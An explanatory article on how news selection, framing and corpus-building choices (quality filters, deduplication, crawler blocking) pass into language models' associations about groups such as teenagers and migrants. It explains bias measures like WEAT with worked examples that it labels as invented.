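# How news and media framing passes into language models and shapes their picture of social groups

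## What is media framing, and how could a model learn it?

A language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words from a very large collection of text, called its training corpus, and can then write new text. What it writes about teenagers, Muslims, migrants or women comes originally from what people have written about them. Journalists wrote some of that text, and many other people copied it, quoted it or argued about it. Journalism is an odd source for learning about people because reporters choose whom to write about and tend to choose people to whom something unusual or bad has happened. Communication scholars have studied these choices since at least the 1960s. More recently, computer scientists have asked whether the same choices appear in the associations that language models attach to social groups, meaning people whom others class together by age, gender, ethnicity, religion,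 nationality, occupation or a similar trait.

### Framing, news selection and stereotype

The usual definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", meaning easier for an audience to notice, understand or remember. Doing so promotes a particular definition of a problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and American support for the rebels' opponents as the remedy.

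Suppose a town closes its youth club, and teenagers start to gather outside the shops in the evening. One local paper prints "Traders call for curfew as teenagers crowd high street". Its rival prints "Teenagers left with nowhere to meet after club closes". Both headlines are accurate, but they frame the problem differently. The first presents it as disorder, with teenagers as the cause and the police as the remedy. The second presents it as a loss that the council caused and money would fix. Entman argues that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey a frame that keeps most readers from a balanced view. A few opposing facts scattered through the story do not undo the frame.

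Framing differs from both topic and tone. *Framing the News* (Alonso del Barrio and Gatica-Perez, 2023) notes that two articles may share the topic of Covid-19 vaccination, but one may stress deaths after vaccination and the other the vaccine as a way out of the epidemic. Tone is easier to confuse with framing. *Decoding News Narratives* (Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi, 2024) gives two headlines for one policy: "Government's heartless cutbacks leave thousands without essential services" and "Government announces reduction in funding for public services". Without the emotional word "heartless", the first headline would still direct attention to the people who lose out. When GPT-4 was asked to detect framed headlines in the same study, it tended to mistake emotional language for framing. Measuring framing by counting negative words risks a similar mistake.

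Framing can change what people choose. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease expected to kill 600 people. They offered participants a choice between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 percent chose the programme. When the psychologists instead said that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 percent chose it.

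News selection happens before framing, when a newsroom decides which events and people to report. In *The Structure of Foreign News*, Galtung and Ruge (1965) argued from general reasoning that unexpected, rare and negative events have the best chance of becoming news. They explained this partly by timing. A fatal accident can happen entirely between two issues of a daily paper, whereas bringing up a child takes years.

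Later counts support what they say about bad news. For *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) read 711 page-lead stories published in ten British newspapers in November 2014. They classed 442 as bad news and 137 as good, with some stories in both. They also concede that published stories reveal as much about treatment as about selection, since a story may count as bad news partly because of how the reporter wrote it. This makes selection and treatment harder to separate in data than in theory.

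The choice of what to report can mislead readers even if every report is true. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of deaths from these causes but received 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people that year. The three outlets made similar choices about what to cover, despite their political differences.

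Accurate reports can still give a misleading picture of a group if they leave out important facts. Global Voices, a citizen-media network, pointed to a study of survey answers from 8.3 million American adolescents, which found that teenagers were dating and drinking less than earlier generations had. A reader could go through a hundred true reports of drunken teenagers without learning this. Coverage can also leave out a group's own views. Young people complained to The Objective (2025), a publication about journalism, that education stories put lawmakers' opinions before theirs.

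Stereotypes differ from both selection and framing. Entman groups them with schemata, the clusters of ideas in a person's mind that guide how that person takes in new information. For example, a newsroom that reports on one teenager with a knife and none of the thousands without one has made a selection. A reporter who presents the knife as the result of bad parenting has framed the story. A reader who crosses the road to avoid anyone in a school uniform has a stereotype. Entman uses "frame" more broadly than this, and finds frames in communicators, texts, receivers and the surrounding culture. The frame in the text matters most for language models, because a text-trained model learns about teenagers only through text.

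### How word counts become a picture of a group

People tend to write about the remarkable, both in newspapers and elsewhere. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme checked word counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.84 million times, compared with 0.73 million for "breathed", and "was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". They called this mismatch between the world and how people describe it reporting bias, and attributed it to the conversational norm of not telling others what they already know. They also expected the bias to vary by genre, and even from one newspaper to another. This variation would let a particular source influence a model in a distinctive way.

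Singh (2024), in the lecture notes *Natural Language Processing*, credits the linguist Zellig Harris with the observation that words in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings, and J. R. Firth with the remark that a word is known by the company it keeps. A program can therefore learn something about the word "teenager" by counting the words that appear near it.

In this invented example, ten sentences from a newspaper and ten from parents' diaries each begin "The teenager". In the newspaper, the next word is "died" four times (in a crash, in a fight, at a festival, in hospital), "stole" three times (a car, a phone, a bicycle), "won" twice (a medal, a scholarship) and "studied" once (for a record fourteen exams). In the diaries, it is "studied" four times (at the kitchen table, with a friend, in bed, on the bus), "slept" three times (until noon, through breakfast, through the film),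 "laughed" twice (at the dog, at a hat) and "stole" once (a parent's slippers).

A very simple language model counts how often each word follows "The teenager" and divides by the number of sentences. The table gives the results for each source, for an equal mixture, and for a mixture with nine diary sentences for every newspaper sentence.

| Next word (all numbers invented) | Newspaper count | Diary count | Newspaper probability | Diary probability | Equal mixture | One newspaper to nine diary |
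|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| died | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| stole | 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| won | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| studied | 1 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| slept | 0 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| laughed | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The mixtures follow a simple rule. If $\lambda$ is the newspaper's share of the sentences that begin "The teenager", then for any next word $w$

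$$P_{\text{mix}}(w)=\lambda P_{\text{news}}(w)+(1-\lambda)P_{\text{diary}}(w).$$

$\lambda$ measures a source's share of the sentences about a group, not its share of the whole corpus. If a newspaper supplies 5 percent of all the text in a corpus but half of the sentences about teenagers, $\lambda$ is 0.5. A source that is small overall can therefore have a large influence on a model's picture of a group that few other writers mention.

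The University of Washington (2025) reports that when Robert Wolfe, a doctoral student, had an AI system complete the sentence "The teenager ____ at school", it filled the blank with "died".

The example mostly shows selection, since the two sources report different events. Framing also affects which words are counted near each other. Coverage of the youth club in one paper would put "teenagers" near "curfew" and "police", and in the other near "council" and "closed". A counting program records differences from both selection and framing, but it can't tell which came from the choice of event and which from how the event was described. Omission also appears in the counts, as the zero beside "slept".

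A word embedding turns such counts into a list of numbers for each word, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. In the order of the table, the newspaper's list for "teenager" is (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) and the diaries' list is (0, 1, 0, 4, 3, 2). If "burglar" comes before "died" once and before "stole" four times elsewhere in the corpus, its list is (1, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0). Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare lists, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. "Burglar" scores 0.71 against the newspaper's "teenager", 0.18 against the diaries' and 0.56 against the equal mixture's. No sentence here contains both words, but their lists are similar because they appear near the same words. Linguists call this second-order co-occurrence; first-order co-occurrence is when two words appear near each other, like "severe" and "storm". The Word Embedding Association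 Test (WEAT), a common measure of bias in embeddings, compares similarities like these.

Embeddings used in practice are harder to interpret than simple count lists. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) contrasts these lists with word2vec, which trains a classifier to predict whether one word is likely to appear near another and keeps the numbers it learns as the embeddings. Those numbers no longer correspond to particular neighbours, but they still depend on which words appear near each other.

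### From the toy to a real model

A modern language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Given only the words "The teenager", the model would do best to reproduce the proportions in the table. But it can also use much more context. After "Police said the teenager", it can use patterns learned from newspapers, and after a page about breakfast, patterns learned from diaries. So a large model may hold several pictures of a group, and the prompt affects which one appears in its output.

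Larger models overcome the skew to some extent, at least for physical facts. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that smaller models exaggerate reporting bias, but very large ones overcame certain types of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) gives a more guarded reading of research on world knowledge, concluding that models partly overcome reporting bias but still tend to reflect the biases of their corpora. Colour may also be an easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, points out that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can assemble a rare combination from common parts. But "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so missing descriptions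 of them are much harder to make up for. None of this work tested social groups. Teenagers' everyday activities seem closer to the "before an exam" example than to the colour of a horse, though that is a guess.

Bias can enter or change at each stage of a model's training. Pretraining, a long run of word prediction on general text, produces a base model. Continued pretraining is more word prediction on a chosen set of texts, such as one newspaper's archive, so it is a convenient way to expose a model to a known amount of one outlet's writing. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) lists the make-up of the training data, algorithms that can amplify its distortions, and post-training as sources of bias. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*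 (2026), using balanced data in fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, reduces bias but does not eliminate it. A finished chatbot may therefore portray teenagers quite differently than its base model does.

### The inheritance claim

The claim that a model inherited its picture of a group from the press depends on a comparison with a second model, trained in the same way on a corpus in which the press, or one newspaper, was absent or had written differently. This second model usually does not exist. If both models would picture the group the same way, the real model did not inherit its picture from that source, however closely it resembles the newspaper.

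In symbols, let $b(C)$ be some measure of the picture that a model forms from corpus $C$, such as the probability of "died" after "The teenager". The effect of having source $S$ in the corpus is

$$b(C)-b(C\setminus S),$$

where $C\setminus S$ is the corpus without that source. In the equal mixture above, removing the newspaper lowers "died" from 0.20 to zero, but lowers "stole" only from 0.20 to 0.10, because of the slippers. Removal takes away the newspaper's selection and its framing together. To isolate framing, an experimenter would have to keep the same events and rewrite the reports.

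When sources overlap, removing one at a time can understate their combined influence. If a second newspaper with the same ten stories is added to the equal mixture, removing one of the two papers lowers the figure for "died" only from 0.27 to 0.20, although together they account for every instance of it. This is a practical concern because the three American outlets were so alike in what they covered.

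For the inheritance claim to hold, three links have to hold together:

1. The press frames the group, or selects stories about it, in some identifiable way.
2. That text, or copies of it, is in the model's training corpus.
3. The text changes the model's picture of the group.

Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Content analysis of newspapers can show how the press treats a group. Showing that the articles are in the corpus requires access to the corpus, and developers usually do not publish its composition in detail, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*. Researchers need an experiment, or a good approximation to one, to show that the text changed the model. Entman similarly warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone who read it. A resemblance between a model's associations and press coverage is not enough either.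 A model that associates teenagers with violent death might have learned this from newspapers, but crime novels, film summaries and posts by worried parents on internet forums contain the same association.

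## How much of the training text is news, and whose news is it?

A newspaper can shape a model's picture of teenagers only if its articles, or copies of them, are in the training corpus. Some early corpora were almost entirely news. In a cleaned sample of the general web, articles by journalists make up about a tenth of the text.

### Counting the news in each corpus

In 2013 Google released a set of word2vec embeddings that later became a standard subject of bias research. Google trained them on about 100 billion words, all from Google News. It did not release the articles, so researchers can't work out what each newspaper contributed.

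Facebook researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model they described in 2019, on about 160 gigabytes of text. Nearly half of it, 76 gigabytes, was news from CC-News, Common Crawl's separate archive of news sites. The archive has since grown much larger, and *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) reports 1.357 billion articles in it from August 2016 to April 2026. American outlets supplied 22.2 percent of them, German outlets 5.5 percent and British outlets 3.7 percent, while 16.6 percent had no identifiable country. Common Crawl finds the articles through publishers' machine-readable feeds and site maps, which favours outlets that maintain them.

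To train GPT-2, also from 2019, OpenAI collected web pages from Reddit links that had at least three upvotes. It never released this corpus, called WebText, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined an open replica, OpenWebText. The BBC and the *Guardian* came first with 1.5 percent of the documents each, followed by the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. The ten largest sites together hold less than 11 percent of the documents, so this list can't establish the paper's claim that mainstream news makes up the overwhelming majority of the corpus. It does show that the news outlets Reddit users shared most were large British and American ones.

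C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited its 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The largest source was Google's patent site, but the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Al Jazeera were among the top 25. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 percent of a sample of the pages. For every thousand pages hosted in the United States, India hosted 34 and Nigeria fewer than one, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a crude guide to where an author lives, but the gap is large.

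The *Washington Post* published its own ranking of C4's sites in April 2023. Half of the top ten were news outlets, and the *New York Times* came fourth. The web has so many sites that even fourth place amounted to only about 0.06 percent of the tokens.

Both C4 counts describe a corpus from 2019, and they count sites rather than kinds of writing. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) had a large language model label web pages by format, then trained a smaller model to reproduce those labels and ran it on 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. News articles, meaning reports on current events by journalists at news organisations, made up 9.0 percent of the tokens. Press releases and announcements by companies, universities and other organisations made up another 3.4 percent.

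That definition leaves out much of what a newspaper prints. Editorials, profiles and long reads fall under "nonfiction writing", which makes up another 6.6 percent and also includes essays and memoirs by non-journalists. Journalism in a broad sense therefore accounts for between 9 and about 16 percent. The smaller model disagreed with the larger one on about 8 percent of the pages the larger one had labelled confidently, so the decimal places are unreliable.

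The share of news also depends on the language. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) reports that news is the most common genre in all seven of its South Slavic web corpora, whereas personal blogs were the most common in the sample that Wettig and colleagues labelled. The two projects used different categories, but a model trained on Macedonian or Montenegrin text probably learns more from the press than one trained on English. A fifth of the news in the Macedonian corpus is about sport, so the people in its news stories are often athletes.

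Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models, is among the newest open corpora. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), 76.1 percent of the 5.9 trillion tokens in its main training mix come from Common Crawl, 13.6 percent from academic PDFs and most of the rest from code and mathematics. News has no separate entry. The developers sorted the web pages by topic but not by format, so a news report about a knife attack and a lawyer's page about knife offences could both be filed under "Crime & Law". *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classed 3.84 percent of a sample from the same corpus as left-leaning and 2.17 percent as right-leaning.

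### Do different outlets bring different pictures?

Dodge and colleagues looked for the origin of a bias that earlier researchers had found in question-answering models. They put 294,000 questions to a model pretrained on C4, and each question compared people of two ethnicities. One described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together, and asked which was a bad driver. The text contained no answer, so the model's choice reflected its associations. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities it most often linked with good qualities, and "Arab" was among those it most often linked with bad ones.

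The researchers then counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. Of these words, 73.2 percent were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7 percent were positive near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles.

Outlets differ, so a corpus with a larger share of Al Jazeera would have a smaller gap. But both outlets had a smaller gap than C4 as a whole, so most of the difference must have come from other newspapers or from text that isn't news. Like other word counts, these reflect both selection (such as more coverage of wars in Arab countries) and framing. Dodge and colleagues state that they have not shown a causal link between these counts and the model's answers.

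### How a quality filter can favour newspaper prose

Much of the web is boilerplate, spam and lists of products. Developers therefore score pages with a program called a quality filter and keep mostly the high scorers. OpenAI built an influential one for GPT-3, its model of 2020. It worked as follows:

1. Collect examples of text with a good reputation. OpenAI used WebText, books and Wikipedia.
2. Collect random pages from Common Crawl as a contrast.
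3. Train a classifier to tell the two apart by their words.
4. Score every Common Crawl page by how closely its words resemble the first group.
5. Keep pages at random, with a much better chance for high scorers.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether a page is true or fair. The classifier gives each word a weight, positive if the word is typical of the reference text and negative if it is typical of random pages. It adds up the weights on a page to get a total $s$, and turns that into a score $q$ between 0 and 1:

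$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Because WebText contains so much news, words typical of news reports tend to get positive weights. In an invented example, "police" and "said" have a weight of 1 each, while "I" and "my" have a weight of −1 each. A news item with "police" and "said" scores 0.88, and a diary entry with "I" and "my" scores 0.12. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), used a random rule that keeps a page with probability $(2-q)^{-9}$, where $q$ is the page's score. The news item therefore has a 36 percent chance of being kept, and the diary entry has a 0.3 percent chance.

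In the earlier mixture, one sentence about a teenager came from a newspaper for every nine from diaries. If each sentence were a page with these scores, the filter would raise the newspaper's share of the sentences from 10 to 92 percent. The probability of "died" after "The teenager" would rise from 0.04 to 0.37, even though no new text about teenagers had been added.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter used to select GPT-3's training text and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The student articles tended to score lower than articles from popular news sites. Among the students' opinion pieces, those with "I", "you" or similar pronouns scored about 5 percentage points lower, other things being equal. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces twice as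 long scored 9 points higher. School newspapers contain teenagers' own writing about their lives, so a filter of this kind keeps less of that writing and more of what professional reporters write about teenagers.

The researchers also found that school newspapers scored higher where homes cost more, more adults had degrees and fewer people lived in the countryside. Each effect was small. A doubling of home values, for example, went with a rise of about 1 percentage point. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only about 14 percent of the variation between schools. The better-known worry is that such filters keep out the poor and the rural, and these data show a modest effect of that kind.

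In another test, 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets scored no differently from 7,700 from unreliable ones, so a fabricated story about migrants that read like news would pass as easily as an accurate one.

Two newer filters use different reference text from older ones and have a different effect on news. FineWeb-Edu rates how educational a page is, while the DCLM project's filter selects pages that resemble a set of texts consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues measured what each filter did to their sample.

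| Pages, as a percentage of all tokens | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Essays, editorials, long reads and similar | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Any format, on family, friends and community | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Any format, on politics and social issues | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

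Both filters reduce the share of short news reports and roughly double the share of essays. Framing may matter more in essays, since an editorial about migrants is written to argue for a particular problem, cause and remedy. FineWeb-Edu also cuts the share of pages about family and friends, such as the diaries in the earlier example, by nearly three quarters, while slightly raising the share about politics. The portrayal of a group could therefore become more political even as the amount of news falls, though the study did not measure how groups are portrayed.

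The filter for Dolma 3 resembles DCLM's and uses chat and question-and-answer text as its examples of good text. If news articles make up the same 3.9 percent of Dolma 3's web pages, they account for about 3 percent of its whole training mix. That is a rough guess, and the true figure may be lower because the developers gave extra weight to science and software.

Cruder filters can also change how a group is portrayed. C4 excludes every page that contained a word from a list of supposedly offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues found that pages mentioning gay or lesbian people were especially likely to be removed. When they read 50 of the removed pages, 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" and 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. The filter also removed 42 percent of documents in African American English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned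 English. The list includes the word "sex", so the filter must have removed many court reports as well.

### One article, many copies

News agencies such as the Associated Press sell the same report to many newspapers, a practice known as syndication. *Southern Newswires* (2025) measured syndication in mid-twentieth-century newspapers from the American South. About 10 million scanned pages held 9.57 million agency articles but only 1.77 million different reports, so each report appeared more than five times on average. On the web, bloggers also repost whole articles, and forum users paste in the paragraph they want to argue about.

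In a corpus with all its copies, an agency reporter's description of a group would count five times for every one from a local reporter. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, which reduces this advantage. *Olmo 3* describes three rounds for its web pages:

- The first round drops every page whose text exactly matches another's. It cut the collection from 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion.
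- Next comes a search for near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers and footers. The test is how much two pages $A$ and $B$ overlap: the number of short word sequences they share, divided by the number found in either, or $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. This left 9.8 billion pages.
- Finally, a program looks for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words, and deletes the extra copies from the pages that contain them. About 9.7 billion pages remained.

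A twenty-word quotation survives all three rounds of deduplication, and so does a report that one journalist has rewritten from another's. If ten papers each put the same police press release into their own words, the corpus keeps ten documents with the same frame. Deduplication therefore removes most of the extra weight a story gains from verbatim copying, but not what it gains from being rewritten. The Olmo developers later repeated some pages on purpose, choosing them by quality score rather than by how often other sites had copied them.

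Copies also make it harder to count news by site. The Olmo developers kept one page from each cluster of near-copies, the one Common Crawl had visited most recently. If a blog reposted a newspaper's article and the crawler reached the blog last, the article stays in the corpus under the blog's address.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much text survives in this way. They took FineWeb-Edu, the corpus made with the filter of that name, and removed every site that had disallowed AI crawlers by January 2025. The share of documents that had at least 50 consecutive tokens in common with a *New York Times* page fell from 0.354 percent to 0.267 percent, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Many of the examples the researchers read were republished articles. Most of a newspaper's text may therefore stay in a corpus after its own site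 is removed.

### Which outlets have closed their doors

A website can publish a file called robots.txt, which tells automated visitors, known as crawlers, which pages they may collect. Compliance is voluntary, but two 2025 studies found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would do so, and publishers soon began to use it. They have to name each company's crawler separately. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists crawlers from Anthropic, Meta, ByteDance and Cohere, along with a setting that controls whether Google may train Gemini on a site.

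The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, was among the first to measure the effect. According to Fan and colleagues, it found that restrictions in force by April 2024 covered 5 to 7 percent of the tokens in C4 and two other large corpora. The group also found that websites' terms of service, which crawlers don't parse, restricted the use of 45 percent of C4.

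News sites block AI crawlers more than most other sites do, and the more reliable outlets block them most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check and found that 34.2 percent blocked GPTBot. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 percent blocked it, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low. It was blocked by 58.0 percent of politically neutral outlets, 19.6 percent of left-leaning ones and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found much the same with a different list of sites: 60.0 percent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23 percent in September 2023.

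Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared releases of FineWeb, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, from 2020 and 2025. The share of tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. Both numbers are far below 9 percent, presumably because most sites that publish news have no such rating. The share from strongly partisan sites rose, but the article gives incompatible figures for the relative increase, from 12 percent to more than 50 percent, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. They do not claim that blocking caused it.

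A shift of this kind could matter for social groups because partisan sites write about them differently. The same researchers sampled five million sentences from each side and looked for words that appeared together more often than on politically balanced sites. On the left, "immigrant" appeared with "Republicans", "border" and "detention"; on the right, it appeared with "illegal", "border" and "Trump". "Muslim" appeared with "Hindu" and "Americans" on the left, and with "Islamic" and "Brotherhood" on the right. "Young" appeared with "women" and "Black" on the left, and with "God" and "church" on the right. The researchers classified sites by which American voters shared their links, so not all of them are news outlets.

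Blocking Common Crawl only stops future collection, because the crawler follows the robots.txt file in place on the day it visits and keeps what it collected earlier. More than 20 percent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens from before 2024 came from pages that sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Training data drawn from the whole archive may therefore include a good newspaper's coverage of teenagers from 2015 but not from 2025.

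Some publishers have sold access instead. OpenAI made agreements with Axel Springer, which owns *Bild*, in 2023 and with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and *The Times*, in 2024. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that all four papers, along with the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others. Different companies' models may therefore draw on different newspapers, and it makes less and less sense to treat "the press" as one source they all share. However, an agreement doesn't prove that the articles went into pretraining, because it may only allow a chatbot to look them up and quote them.

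These counts of blocking and licensing date from September 2025. They may well be different in late 2026, because publishers can quickly edit the file and licensing contracts expire. The CC-News archive took in 18.1 million articles in November 2022, its busiest month, and fewer from 2023 on. Lazzaroni and colleagues think the drop may be due to publishers blocking Common Crawl, but the archive was still collecting news in April 2026.

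Even if all news publishers withdrew their work, only a small part of the training text would be lost. After removing sites that blocked crawlers, Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, which reduced the remaining tokens by about 4 percent. Models with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) did about as well on general-knowledge tests when trained without those publishers as with them. The tests did not cover social groups, so they can't show whether the models' picture of those groups changed.

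### What publishers say in copyright disputes

Many of the larger-sounding figures come from publishers who want payment. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it said it accounted for 1.23 percent of the sources in OpenWebText2, a later replica of OpenAI's collection. The figure seems sound, since Gururangan and colleagues counted 1.1 percent of documents in the earlier replica. But the choice of corpus helps the newspaper's case, because its share of tokens in C4 was about a twentieth of that.

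The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body for publishers, argued in October 2023 that some popular training datasets give publishers' content between 5 and almost 100 times the weight it has in Common Crawl. At 100 times the weight, a newspaper that supplies 0.01 percent of Common Crawl would supply 1 percent of the dataset. The Alliance is probably right that developers have favoured its members' writing, given how the GPT-3 filter worked, but its figure is a ratio, so it can't be compared with the 9 percent share that Wettig and colleagues measured.

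## What do word embeddings learn about groups from news and web text?

Word embeddings are older and much simpler than today's chatbots, but they suit this question well because a researcher can train one on a single newspaper and then calculate how close the word for a group is to "crime" or "honest". Much of the early evidence that stereotypes pass from text into software comes from word embeddings.

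### How to measure an association

It helps to picture a word's list of numbers, or vector, as an arrow. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two arrows and ignores their length. For vectors $x$ and $y$ with $n$ numbers each, it is

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity can't fall below 0 with simple word counts, but embeddings also contain negative numbers, so it can go as low as −1 when two arrows point in opposite directions. It ignores the arrows' lengths, which is useful because, with simple word counts, a word that appears twice as often in the same contexts has an arrow twice as long.

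A single cosine is hard to interpret, since nobody knows in advance whether 0.3 is a lot. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) therefore makes a comparison. It uses two lists of target words, $X$ and $Y$, which usually stand for two groups, and two lists of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word $w$ gets a score for how much closer it is to $A$ than to $B$:

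$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}.$$

Its maximum is 2, which it reaches when all the words in $X$ share one score and all the words in $Y$ share a lower one.

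In a small example, each word's vector has two numbers. List $A$ contains only "gift", with the vector (2, 0), and list $B$ contains only "prison", with the vector (0, 3). "Neighbour" and "resident" form $X$, and "refugee" and "migrant" form $Y$.

| Word (all numbers invented) | Vector | Cosine with "gift" | Cosine with "prison" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neighbour | (5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
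| resident | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| refugee | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| migrant | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The average score is 0.84 for $X$ and 0.10 for $Y$, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.39. The effect size is therefore (0.84 − 0.10) / 0.39, or about 1.9.

That effect size is close to the maximum, but it does not show that this embedding links migrants with prison. None of the four words is closer to "prison" than to "gift". WEAT measures only whether one group is closer to the pleasant words than the other group is, so a large effect size can mean that the text is hostile to one group, or that it is friendly to both and friendlier to one.

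To check whether a result could be luck, researchers divide the target words into two equal lists in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original one. There are only six ways to divide four words, so the lowest possible probability here is one in six, which is too high to rule out luck. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 divisions, so the probability can be as low as one in 12,870. This probability concerns only the choice of words and doesn't measure how many writers share the association.

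### Google News compared with the wider web

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found considerable gender bias in word embeddings trained on Google News, even though professional journalists wrote much of the text. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a direction in the embedding, then looked at where occupations fell along it. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were nearest the "she" end, while "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were nearest the "he" end. For each occupation, they also asked ten American crowd workers how stereotypically female or male it was, and these ratings correlated moderately (0.51) with the ranking in the embedding.

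They then searched for pairs of words that differ in roughly the same direction as "she" and "he", and found 150. At least half of the raters judged 72 of these pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and judged 29 to reflect a stereotype, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

These associations depend on the neighbours that words share as well as on which words appear side by side. Because of reporting bias, "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", so counting such phrases alone would suggest that nurses are mostly men. In the embedding, "nurse" is still closer to "woman" than to "man", because it shares more neighbours with "woman". Embeddings can therefore correct some reporting bias, but the same process can also pick up a stereotype that no sentence states.

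Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the occupation test on an embedding trained on a crawl of the web. The resulting ranking of occupations by their association with women or men was similar to the news embedding's, with a correlation of 0.81, so these associations aren't peculiar to news.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017) and made a wider comparison. They took their word lists from psychology studies, mostly ones that used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words. They mainly tested embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl with GloVe, a method based on how often words appear near each other. They then ran the same tests on the Google News embeddings. The table gives seven of their ten effect sizes. A positive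 number means the group named first is closer to the attribute named first.
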